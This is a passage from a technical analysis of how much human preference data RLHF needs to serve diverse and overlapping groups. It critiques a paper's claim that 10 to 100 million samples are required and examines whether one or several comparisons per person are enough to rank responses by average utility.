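This example assumes that some model in the class makes no errors in any group, which is impossible when members of the same group disagree. Without that assumption, earlier algorithms with the lowest sample complexity needed on the order of log(K)/ε² rounds. For 193 countries and ε = 0.05, that is about 2,100 successive waves of recruitment, which a developer can't organise. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reduce the number to about √K, again leaving out constants and logarithms, so a developer would need about 14 rounds, which is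 plausible for a large survey.

The guarantee is relative to OPT, which can be bad. Suppose 90% of one group choose A on the salary question and 90% of another choose B. A model that always gives A is wrong 90% of the time in the second group. The best a model can do for both groups is to pick at random, which is wrong half the time in each. More data won't change that, because the two groups want different things from the same model.

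A model that knows which group a user belongs to could give each group what it wants. But if it can behave completely differently for each group, its class has a VC dimension of dK instead of d, and learning one model no longer takes less data than learning a separate model for each group. One model therefore needs less data to the extent that the groups agree, or that their differences follow a pattern simple enough for a small class of models to capture.

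### Optimising for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, applies a similar objective to language models. It trains a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group has the lowest. Unlike the learner in *On-Demand Sampling*, it uses an existing dataset and can't collect more examples from a group that has too few.

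The worst-off group may then also have the worst reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) point out that the error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from that group, however large the full dataset. They tested the consequences by dividing datasets into a simulated majority and minority and varying the minority's share. In a film review task, the majority preferred short reviews, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. With school mathematics problems, the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority mostly about whether the answer taught through guiding questions.

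The table gives the minority's average score under MaxMin-RLHF. The last row is for a model trained on the true preferences instead of estimated ones.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 15% | not reported | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| True preferences | 0.81 | 0.41 |

On film reviews, the score falls steadily as the minority shrinks. In a related version of that task, the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. On mathematics, the scores are lower when the minority's share is below 15%, but they rise again at 1%. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a method that shares part of the reward model between groups. Its score on film reviews fell only from 0.72 to 0.69, but on mathematics it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority made up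 15% or 20% of the data.

The experiments used small language models, with computer programs in place of human annotators, so the 20% threshold may not apply elsewhere. The threshold also probably depends on the number of comparisons from the minority rather than their share of the dataset. The error bound depends on that number, and because each dataset had a fixed size, a smaller share always meant fewer comparisons. A 1% group in a dataset 20 times as large would have as many comparisons as a 20% group in the original.

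Even with plenty of data, protecting the worst-off group may do little for the others. Brodkey and colleagues make this point about a related method that minimises the largest training loss of any group. A group whose loss is below the largest can still be far from the best result it could have had.

### Overlapping groups

Brodkey and colleagues have a more demanding goal: to do well by every group compared with what would be best for that group, even when groups overlap. A 25-year-old woman in Kenya belongs to a country, an age band and a sex, but a chatbot can give her only one response to her question. If each group had its own model, it would be unclear which one to use for her. Training a model for each combination of memberships would solve this, but K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, and each would have very little data.

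Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), deals with one prompt that has m candidate responses. It produces a policy that gives each user a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the m responses, which depends on the user's groups. Each person in training answers one comparison. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a lottery and a weight for each group.
2. When a new person arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups that the person belongs to, according to their weights.
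3. Ask the person to compare two of the responses.
4. Update the lottery of each of those groups towards responses that do well against the current mixture, and raise the weights of groups whose lotteries beat it.
5. After everyone has answered, average the policies from all the rounds.

A single answer therefore provides training data for every group the person belongs to. The lotteries must also stay within a distance τ of a reference lottery. This constraint resembles the penalty in ordinary RLHF that keeps a language model close to the original model.

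The theorem concerns how much a group could gain from a different lottery. Take any fixed lottery and compare its responses with those of the learned policy, using random members of a group. Its margin is the probability that it wins minus the probability that it loses. After T people have answered, with probability at least 1 − δ, no allowed lottery has a margin above

8√(RH/(Tp)) + 8RH/(Tp)

in any group, where p is that group's share. H is the sum of τ, log(2K/δ) and a term that grows like log K and barely depends on T. R depends on how the algorithm chooses the comparisons.

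The number of people needed for a given margin thus grows with 1/p, as it does for random draws, but only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For example, there might be 200 overlapping groups, the smallest with a 1% share, and four responses with no limit on the lotteries. For a margin of 0.1, where the challenger wins 55% of the time, the formula then gives about 35 million people. Doubling the number of groups raises that figure by about 8%, and halving the smallest group's share doubles it.

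Active sampling reduces R. If the algorithm picks both responses at random, R is the number of possible pairs, which is m(m − 1)/2 for m responses. In active sampling, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and the other at random from the rest, and R falls to m − 1. Fewer comparisons go to pairs of responses that the policy would rarely give. With four responses, R falls from 6 to 3, so the example needs about 35 million people instead of the 71 million needed when pairs are chosen at random. With 20 responses, R falls from 190 to 19.

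These totals are sufficient but probably far higher than necessary. For comparison, 73,800 random draws are enough to estimate a single win share in a 1% group to within five points. GLHF has a harder task, but much of the difference comes from constants in the proof, such as the 8, which alone multiplies the requirement by about 64.

The experiments also suggest that much less data can be enough. Brodkey and colleagues used data from a public tasting in which people rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, with about 3,000 people for training and the rest for testing. One of the six overlapping groups was everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They measured distortion, which is the average utility of a group's best fixed lottery divided by the average utility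 the group got from the policy. A distortion of 1 means the policy matches that lottery, and higher values are worse.

GLHF had an average distortion of 1.08 in the worst group across runs. Nash learning from human feedback, which learns a single lottery for everybody, had 1.28. Serving the four coffees with equal probability, without any training, gave 1.12. The single lottery did worse than no training on this measure because it lowered average utility for several groups, even though it raised it for the whole population.

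The good result in this experiment came from the data, because the theorem guarantees almost nothing here. With 3,000 people, six groups and δ = 0.05, its bound on the margin is about 0.85 even for the group that includes everyone, and the largest possible margin is 1.

Active sampling made only a small difference to the final result for coffee, 1.08 compared with 1.09. It helped more in a second experiment, in which a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" There, active sampling reached about the same distortion with 674 comparisons as random pairs did with twice as many. GLHF's final worst-group distortion in that experiment was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for a single lottery.

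Each experiment has at most six responses to one question, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data. GLHF also needs data on each user's groups, both in training and when it answers. A chatbot may have access to a user's country and language, but many people would not want to tell it their religion.

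## Is the claim that 10 to 100 million samples are needed correct?

*Position*, the 2025 paper on trade-offs in RLHF, claims that "true global representation" requires 10 to 100 million samples. This is wrong for the target the paper defines, but about right for a much harder one. The paper formally defines representativeness in terms of one average over the whole population. By Hoeffding's bound, 18,445 random respondents are enough to estimate such an average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Tens of millions of people are needed only for something like one-point accuracy in each of 1,000 separate groups.

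### The alignment trilemma

Subramanyam Sahoo and three co-authors wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They argue that no RLHF system can have all three of these properties:

- **ε-representativeness:** the system's estimate of how much people value its behaviour is within ε of the population's true average.
- **Polynomial tractability:** the samples and computing steps required grow no faster than fixed powers of quantities such as 1/ε and log(1/δ).
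- **δ-robustness:** when circumstances change or somebody attacks the system, its average value to people stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

They call this the Alignment Trilemma. They claim that achieving both ε ≤ 0.01 and δ ≤ 0.001 for a global population takes a number of operations at least proportional to 2^d, where d is the number of context dimensions. Each extra dimension would double that minimum.

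That bound counts computing steps. *Position* separately claims that developers now collect 10³ to 10⁴ samples from similar annotators, but that global representation requires 10⁷ to 10⁸. The abstract states this figure, but neither the main text nor any appendix derives it. *Position* appeared on 23 November 2025, and the workshop's page for it gave the same numbers in May 2026.

### Testing the figure against the paper's own definition

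A policy π is ε-representative if

|average of V(π) over the population − estimate of V(π)| ≤ ε

where V(π) is how much a person values the policy, and the estimate comes from the reward model. The definition lets V be any number, so an error of 0.01 has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses a scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's bound gives 18,445 people for a failure probability of 0.05 and 38,005 for 0.001. Even the larger number is about 263 times smaller than 10 million.

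Sahoo and colleagues use δ for the failure probability when they define tractability, but when they define robustness they use it for the chance that a change in circumstances makes the policy unacceptable. Only the failure probability affects how many people are needed to estimate an average.

The sample size in Hoeffding's bound depends on 1/ε² and log(1/δ), so it meets the paper's own condition for tractable sampling. The bound Qiu proved for choosing a policy from data also meets this condition if the VC dimension is used as the dimension of the problem. Neither bound grows with the size of the population.

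A bad policy can also easily satisfy the definition, which only requires an accurate estimate of how much people value the policy on average. Suppose 90% of people value a policy at 0.8 and the other 10% value it at 0.1. The average is 0.73, so a reward model that estimates 0.73 is perfectly representative, even though the policy serves a tenth of the population badly. If everybody values a policy at 0.1, an estimate of 0.1 is perfectly representative too. Sahoo and colleagues clearly want more than this, because they describe the goal as capturing "pluralistic moral perspectives across cultures, demographics, and contexts".

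Their description of current systems also suggests that most of the error comes from something other than sample size. They estimate that these systems have an error of about 0.3 with around 1,000 samples. But 1,000 independent random respondents would give an error of at most 0.043 with 95% confidence, and 21 would be enough to keep it below 0.3. If the error really is 0.3, nearly all of it must come from who answers, what the developer asks or how the developer combines the answers. Collecting 10 million samples in the same way would not remove most of that error.

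### Several different sample requirements

The paper's other statements about sample size disagree with the headline figure. The table shows what they imply for a world population of 8.23 billion and ε = 0.01. The formulas are lower bounds up to an unstated constant, set to 1 in the table.

| Requirement in *Position* | Samples for the whole world |
|---|---|
| "True global representation" | 10 million to 100 million |
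| Proportional to the population, without active learning | 8.2 billion |
| Proportional to the population's square root, with active learning in a clustered population | 91,000 |
| Population × number of perturbations / ε², with one perturbation | 82 trillion |

Active learning here means asking people only about questions where the model is uncertain.

Sahoo and colleagues write the last requirement as Ω(|A|·|H|/ε²) and call it exponential. |H| is the size of the population, and |A| is the number of perturbations, such as attacks or changes in circumstances. The formula is linear in both, so doubling the population doubles the requirement. The requirement would grow exponentially if |A| grew exponentially, for example if the developer had to protect the system in all 2^100 combinations of 100 yes-or-no features of the context. Sahoo and colleagues do mention 2^100 possible contexts.

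Even so, the formula can't be a true minimum for estimating an average. With a single perturbation and ε = 0.01, it gives 10,000 samples for every person alive, but a census that asked everyone once for their own valuation would have no sampling error.

Robustness, as the paper defines it, also doesn't require the developer to test every perturbation, because the definition concerns a perturbation drawn at random. If a policy passes 2,995 random tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in a thousand. To decide whether it passes, the developer could have people value the policy under each test. It takes 58,468 people to be 95% confident that all 2,995 averages are accurate to within 0.01. If each person judged every test, the total would be about 175 million judgements. That is an enormous survey, but its size doesn't depend on |A| or |H|.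 Separately, finding a policy that passes might still take an impractical amount of computation.

It is also unclear whether the samples are people or comparisons. The symbol m stands for 10³ to 10⁴ comparisons in the description of RLHF, but for a pool of about 10³ annotators in the discussion of representativeness. The range of 10³ to 10⁴ fits neither number for InstructGPT, which had about 40 contractors and at least 200,000 comparisons.

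### Where the figure might come from

One possible origin is the factor 1/(ε²δ). At the authors' thresholds it equals 1/(0.0001 × 0.001), or exactly 10⁷, the lower end of their range. The factor appears in their bound on computing operations, which is proportional to

2^d / (ε²nδ)

where n appears to be the size of the population. They say that the difficulties begin at about d = 50 and n = 10⁶. With those values and the thresholds above, the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, which matches the lowest total they quote, 10¹⁶. So they may have put these thresholds into the formula, but they don't explain how they obtained either number. The formula also has n in the denominator, so a larger population would reduce the bound, which is the opposite of what the paper argues.

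If the claim comes from 1/(ε²δ), it greatly overstates the number of people needed to estimate an average. That formula resembles Chebyshev's inequality, which gives 1/(4ε²δ), or 2.5 million people, at the same thresholds. Hoeffding's bound guarantees the same accuracy and confidence with 38,005 people. The people and their preferences are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the inequality used.

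### Targets that would require tens of millions

Suppose a developer wants the average in each of 1,000 groups to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence that all 1,000 estimates are that accurate. The union bound allows each group a failure probability of 0.05/1,000. The number of people per group is then

ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 52,984

or about 53 million in total, near the middle of the claimed range. This is a reconstruction and not the authors' argument. They do discuss training on data from separate demographic groups, but they never say how many groups they have in mind.

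A target of this size is at least imaginable. The table applies the same accuracy and joint confidence to some of the groupings from the previous section.

| Groups | Number of groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 1 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
| Countries | 193 | 44,758 | 8.6 million |
| Countries and 4 age bands | 772 | 51,690 | 39.9 million |
| Reconstruction | 1,000 | 52,984 | 53.0 million |
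| Countries, 4 age bands and 2 sexes | 1,544 | 55,156 | 85.2 million |

The totals are again slightly too high because of very small countries, but the choice of ε affects them far more. For 1,000 groups, the total falls from 53 million to 5.9 million at ε = 0.03 and to 2.1 million at ε = 0.05.

For comparison, the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running social surveys, has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a dataset based on this survey and gives the difficulty of reaching global scale through crowdsourcing as one reason for using it. The survey averages about 1,700 people per country, enough to estimate one country's average to within 3.3 points if they were a simple random sample. The reconstruction would need about 340 times as many respondents.

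It is debatable whether anyone should want 1,000 separate estimates. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions to see whether the extra detail is real. They also warn that a model that produces false differences between groups amplifies stereotypes. If young and old people in a country answer alike, the developer can combine the two groups and recruit fewer respondents.

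A similar number of samples is needed even without dividing people into groups, if the task is to choose among all possible policies on a fixed list of prompts. For 2,000 prompts with two responses each, the uniform-convergence formula gives 6.9 million person–prompt pairs at ε = 0.01. The requirement reaches 10 million at about 2,900 prompts and 100 million at about 28,900. These numbers allow for policies with no pattern across prompts, so far fewer pairs could be enough for a language model. Meeting this target still wouldn't protect minorities.

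### What the authors get right

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They describe their treatment as deliberately abstract and their complexity results as "sketches" that may overstate the resources needed in particular cases. They also say they haven't established how much representativeness is enough in practice, or tested how representative current systems are. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where they write "we prove" and give precise thresholds, but it makes the sample figure look more like an illustration than a theorem.

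The paper's concern about narrow annotator pools doesn't depend on the figure. The paper describes how developers choose annotators from similar backgrounds to reduce disagreement, then give more weight to those who agree with the rest. Suppose 80 out of 100 annotators hold one view and 20 hold another, and each annotator's weight is proportional to the share of the pool that agrees with them. The majority's total weight is 80 × 0.8 = 64 and the minority's is 20 × 0.2 = 4, so a fifth of the annotators get about 6% of the influence. The minority's share would be the same with 80 million and 20 million annotators.

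Coyne makes a related point about reforms to annotation. A representative pool of annotators must roughly match the makeup of the population, so a pool can be diverse without being representative. Even a representative pool may not help much if the reward model doesn't account for how the annotators disagree. Recruiting 52,984 people from each of 1,000 groups would produce a very diverse pool, but it would be representative only if the groups were equal in size.

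The claim that projects meant to capture cultural differences can be small is also correct. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports a dataset with 924 participants and 6,402 annotations from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Both counts are roughly within the 10³ to 10⁴ range.

The paper's most useful proposal may be that developers should disclose their estimated ε for each demographic group. This would reveal errors that the paper's formal definition allows, and it would set a target for "representation" that could be used to calculate a sample size. The paper also warns that companies could use the trilemma to excuse biased systems, and says that current systems could improve a lot before reaching any theoretical limit.

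No published reply appears to have tested the figure of 10 to 100 million. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the name "Alignment Trilemma" for a different set of goals: improving a measured objective, making sure the objective reflects what people want, and keeping the improvement under new conditions. It presents these goals as an engineering checklist and explicitly not as an impossibility result, because a method can sometimes improve all three.

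Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves a lower bound on how much a group of humans and AI systems must communicate to approximately agree on every objective. This bound becomes a serious obstacle when there are many people or many objectives. But a developer estimating an average doesn't need the population to agree and doesn't need to hear from most of it, so the result doesn't support a minimum of 10 million survey responses.

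## Is one comparison per person enough?

One comparison per person is enough to learn which of two responses a population chooses more often, but generally not which has the higher average utility, even if every adult on Earth answers. A single choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one response to the other. Asking the same person to make the same choice several times gives some of that information, because people change their answers more often when they value the responses about equally.

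### What single comparisons reveal

Estimating a win share to within five points takes 738 people who answer once each. A developer who only wants to know which of two responses is more popular may need fewer people, because the estimate just has to fall on the correct side of 50%.

The number depends on how close the contest is. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, measure this by the margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. If ε is the margin as a fraction of all votes, the more popular of two responses has a win share of 50% + ε, and Hoeffding's bound gives

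n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula has 1/δ instead of 2/δ because only an error in one direction changes the winner. To identify the winner with 95% confidence, 150 people are enough if the win share is 60%, 600 if it is 55% and 14,979 if it is 51%.

Contests between more than two candidates behave similarly. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) covers scoring rules, which award points for each place in a voter's ranking. Estimating the margin among m candidates takes on the order of log(m/δ)/ε² voters, however large the electorate, but each voter supplies a full ranking instead of one comparison. A developer might instead want the response that comes first in the most countries, which resembles an election by districts. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (2026) gives a method that is nearly optimal when the number of candidates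 is fixed. It is still unknown whether the number of queries needed must grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Single comparisons can also be used to estimate each response's Borda score, which is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by this score. With 20 responses to one prompt, about 13,400 people are enough to estimate all 20 scores to within five percentage points, since each comparison counts towards two scores.

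Nash learning from human feedback needs more detailed data. It finds a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in a majority of choices, which requires the win share of every pair. Twenty responses form 190 pairs, and the union bound requires 1,788 people per pair, or about 340,000 in total. A lottery calculated from those estimates wins at least 45% of choices against any single response.

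### How the less popular response can have the higher average utility

Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to that person's utilities multiplied by β, the inverse temperature. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. When two responses differ in utility as much as possible, a person picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99.3% of the time if β is 5.

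The table shows a population with β = 5 that contains two groups.

| | Share of people | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30% | +1.0 | 99.3% |
| Second group | 70% | −0.3 | 18.2% |
| Whole population | 100% | +0.09 | 42.6% |

A has the higher average utility but loses the vote. People in the first group feel more than three times as strongly as those in the second, but their chance of choosing A can't exceed 100%, so the extra strength hardly affects the result.

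A sample of 272 people is enough to be 95% confident that B is more popular. A larger sample only makes the developer more certain of B. But A would also have a win share of 42.6% in a different population where everybody prefers B by 0.06. With one comparison per person, the data from these two populations follow exactly the same distribution, so no method can tell them apart, even though A is better on average in the first and B in the second.

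A second answer from each person distinguishes the two populations. If everyone were alike, a person would choose A both times with probability 0.426², or 0.181. In the divided population the probability is 0.319, because most people who choose A the first time belong to the group that nearly always chooses it. About 315 people answering twice are enough to distinguish these probabilities with 95% confidence.

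The reversal also depends on β. If β were 1 and the utilities were unchanged, A would win 51.7% of choices, and single comparisons would give the correct order. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences, so win shares closely follow average utility when β is small. When β is large, the curve flattens for people with strong preferences, and their choices stop reflecting how strong those preferences are.

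### The cost of relying on single comparisons

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They adapt a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of the best possible average utility.

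When each person answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

once there are many responses to choose from. This holds even with infinitely many people.

| β | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper bound on distortion for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof constructs a population in which one response is better than the rest but wins no more often. With β = 5, about 2.5% of people value this special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The special response's average utility is therefore 2.53 times that of any other response. But each response wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other, so a method using one comparison per person can find the special one only by luck.

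Collecting more answers from each person could reveal the special response, but only if the method takes into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many answers each person gives, the same lower bound applies to every method that avoids responses that lose to all others by majority vote. This includes standard RLHF and Nash learning. A developer who collects several answers per person but pools them as if they came from different people would therefore get no better guarantee.

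Nash learning achieves the lower bound exactly, so no method has a better guarantee for single comparisons. It does so even with the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version. RLHF does much worse with that penalty, as its distortion can grow exponentially with β. The results for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

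An example with three responses, A, B and C, shows how RLHF goes wrong. Suppose β is 5, and 3% of people value B at 1 and A and C at 0. The other 97% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. A has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for B. But people choose B over C 3.6% of the time, and A over C only 3.2% of the time. If C appears 200 times as often as A or B in the data, comparisons with C dominate the training and RLHF scores B above A.

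If the original language model almost never gives C, the penalty rules C out, and RLHF moves the model towards B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. Nash learning would choose A, which beats B in 71% of choices.

These worst cases show that some of the loss doesn't depend on sample size, though not how much average utility real users lose. In the formulas for finite samples, the error from having too few people shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but the distortion remains.

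### Why the developer needs to know who answered

If a dataset contains several answers per person but doesn't record which answers came from the same person, it is no more informative about disagreement than a set of single comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average utility from such data. The result covers any choice rule in which the probability of choosing a response changes smoothly with utility, so replacing the Bradley–Terry model with a similar rule would not solve the problem.

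They also show that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss over the recorded comparisons, can't learn how much utility differences vary between people. Linking two answers from the same person makes an approximate estimate possible. In the two-group example, the probability that both answers go to A is 0.319, and the square of A's win share is 0.181. The difference, 0.138, is the variance in people's chance of choosing A. To link the answers, the developer needs only an anonymous code for each annotator.

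Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. The correction is approximate and gets less accurate as people differ more, but the error it addresses can be serious. Suppose one third of people strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but DPO ranks medium ones first.

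The ranking that DPO learns can also depend on which alternatives the developer includes most often. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, showing some answer options more often than others could change the order of the Borda scores, and for 136 of those it could change the top answer.

With much richer data, DPO can learn the correct policy. Suppose a population has several types of people in equal numbers, and one person of each type judges every pair of responses. When they all agree, the odds that they chose A over B are the product of their individual odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of that product is proportional to the average difference in utility. A loss that uses only the unanimous cases therefore leads to the best policy.

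Using only the pairs on which all types agree wastes most of the data when people disagree. If ten types each choose at random, they are unanimous on about one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this form can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their scores.

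One experiment tested the unanimous method on chatbot responses, with three simulated types of people who preferred different lengths. The reward model trained with this method agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For models trained with DPO, the method raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%.

### How many repeated answers are necessary?

A developer that knows who gave each answer still has to decide how many times to ask each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026) answer this in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* for the case where the goal is to rank several language models by average utility.

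Each sample in their setup is a random person with a random task, which they call a context. The person compares two models on that task d times. Given the person's utilities, the answers are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β. The utilities must lie between 0 and 1 but are otherwise unrestricted, so one person's answers may give no information about another's.

Aiyer and Shao look for the smallest d that allows recovery of the ranking with probability at least 1 − δ when the average utilities of any two models differ by at least ε. They allow any number of contexts. If d is too small, no number of people is enough to recover the ranking with that probability.

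#### Why simple averaging needs so many answers

The obvious method estimates each person's utility difference from how often A won, then averages over people. Each person's true difference lies between −1 and 1, so the method cuts off any estimate outside that range.

This cut-off causes a bias. If somebody's true difference is 1, chance can make the estimate too low but never too high. The proportion of wins in d answers typically varies by about 1/√d, and the bias is of the same order. Suppose slightly more than a third of people prefer A by 1, and the rest prefer B by 0.5. A is slightly better on average, but the bias lowers the estimates for the people who prefer A, so the method can rank B first. Adding more people only brings the average estimate closer to the wrong value. To make the bias smaller than ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² answers per context.

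In the earlier example with 30% and 70% groups, the true average difference is +0.09. Simple averaging tends towards −0.15 with one answer per person and −0.08 with four. It first gets the order right with eight answers per person.

#### Why log(1/ε) answers are enough

Let p be a person's chance of choosing A and q = 1 − p. In the Bradley–Terry model, their utility difference is ln(p/q)/β, which is also equal to an infinite sum:

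(1/β) · [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …]

The developer can estimate each term from observed answers. For example, p³ is the chance that three answers are all A, so three answers give an unbiased estimate of the third term. With d answers, the developer can estimate the first d terms without bias. The error comes only from the missing terms, which shrink exponentially as d grows, so the required number of answers grows only with log(1/ε).

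The resulting method is easy to calculate. If A wins W of d answers, the estimate of the person's utility difference is

(H(W) − H(d − W)) / β

where H(k) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H(0) is 0. If A wins three out of four, for instance, the estimate is 0.83/β. Aiyer and Shao also give a method that keeps the cut-off but replaces each possible estimate with a corrected value. It needs a similar number of answers per context but may need more contexts.

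#### Why no method can do better

If a person chooses A with probability p, and q = 1 − p, then any particular sequence of d answers, w of them for A, has probability p^w · q^(d−w). This is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so its average over the population depends only on the first d moments of p, which are the averages of p, p², ..., p^d. Two populations with the same first d moments therefore produce the same distribution of answers, but their average utilities can still differ because utility is the logarithm of p/q, which is not a polynomial in p.

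Here is an example for d = 2, again with β = 5. In one population, 30% of people prefer A by 1 and 70% prefer B by about 0.18. In the other, 30% prefer B by 1 and 70% prefer A by about 0.18. On average, A is better by 0.17 in the first population and B is better by the same amount in the second. If everyone compares A and B twice, then in both populations 35.4% choose A both times, 35.4% choose B both times and 29.1% choose each once. Two answers per person can therefore reveal that people disagree without showing which response is better on average.

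A third answer per person distinguishes the two populations, because 31.1% of people in the first choose A all three times, compared with 25.2% in the second. But for any d, Aiyer and Shao can construct another pair of populations that d answers per person can't distinguish. The largest possible difference in average utility between two such populations shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of answers necessary per person also grows with log(1/ε).

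The strong dependence on β is hard to see in the logarithm. The numbers in the table come from the formulas in Aiyer and Shao's proofs. Every method needs at least the lower numbers, and the higher ones are guaranteed to be enough for the harmonic method.

| Smallest difference ε | Answers per context, β = 1 | Answers per context, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 23 | 3 to 1,365 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 28 | 9 to 1,605 |
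| 0.001 | 3 to 36 | 17 to 1,948 |

Reducing the difference from 0.01 to 0.001 adds few answers relative to the total, but raising β from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of answers needed for the guarantee by more than 50. A decisive person almost always gives the same answer, so it takes many repetitions to find out how strong the preference is. In the 30%–70% example, the harmonic method needs 21 answers per person to get the order right, while simple averaging needs eight. The harmonic method's advantage is certain only for the hardest populations and very small differences.

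#### Asking most people only once or twice

Even a few dozen repetitions would be hard to get from ordinary users. LM Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models, averaged fewer than three votes per user in its January 2024 data. Aiyer and Shao therefore propose a method in which most people answer only a few times.

1. For each context, draw a random number K of answers to collect. Small values are common and large ones are rare.
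2. Use the K answers to estimate the first K terms of the sum.
3. Divide each term by the probability of collecting enough answers to estimate it. The few people who answer many times then make up for the terms missing from everyone else.

The technique is called Russian roulette, after a method from early computer simulation. The maximum number of answers still grows with log(1/ε), but the average stays constant. With the settings from Aiyer and Shao's experiments, the average is at most 2.3 answers per context for β = 1, and the same formula gives 5.7 for β = 5. Aiyer and Shao also describe a version with no maximum, which a developer can use without knowing ε in advance.

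Both this method and the harmonic one need on the order of

(M/ε²) · log(M/δ)

contexts to rank M models. Apart from constants, that is the same dependence on ε as for estimating a win share. Repeated answers are therefore an additional requirement and don't replace a large sample of people.

#### The experiments

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated people with β = 1. In the most divided population, they varied the smallest difference in average utility between any two of five models. The table shows how many answers per context (d) each method needed to rank the models correctly, given unlimited contexts. They tried only certain values of d, so the true minimum may be lower.

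| Smallest difference | Simple averaging | Corrected values | Harmonic | Russian roulette (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1,024 | 12 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.2 |

One comparison per person was enough when the difference was at least 0.02, even in this population. It was also enough at a difference of 0.015 when people disagreed less. These results are consistent with the low distortion at β = 1. A larger β would probably make single comparisons fail more often.

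In a second experiment, they divided prompts from LM Arena into 30 clusters and based the utilities on how well five language models had done in each cluster. They set the smallest difference in average utility to 0.005. With the clusters in their original proportions, one answer per context was enough. When the researchers changed the proportions to make the problem as hard as possible for simple averaging, it needed 96 answers per context, while the harmonic method needed four.

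They also fixed d at 32 for this hard case and varied the number of contexts. The harmonic method found the full ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in almost all of them with a million. Russian roulette did so in 9% with 100,000 contexts, 64% with a million and almost all with ten million. It collects fewer answers from each person, but its estimates vary more, so it may need many more people. Simple averaging almost never succeeded, and its success rate fell to zero as the number of contexts grew.

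### Are repeated answers really independent?

All these methods assume that each time a person faces the same choice, they decide afresh. A real annotator may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent or to save effort. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where repeated answers can be perfectly correlated.

If everyone repeats their first answer, a hundred answers from each person contain no more information than one. The methods above would also go wrong, because someone who narrowly chose A would look completely certain. In the 30%–70% example, 42.6% of people would seem to firmly prefer A and 57.4% to firmly prefer B, so the developer would again conclude that B has the higher average utility.

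A developer could hide the repetition by waiting several weeks or rewording the prompt, but people's opinions can change in that time, and a reworded prompt may not present the same choice. Aiyer and Shao's experiments use independent answers generated by computer, so they don't test how well either method would work with real people.

The methods also assume that β is known and the same for everybody. They measure β multiplied by the difference in utility, so someone who is twice as decisive as another person with the same utilities counts twice as much in the average.

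### Assuming symmetry instead of collecting repeats

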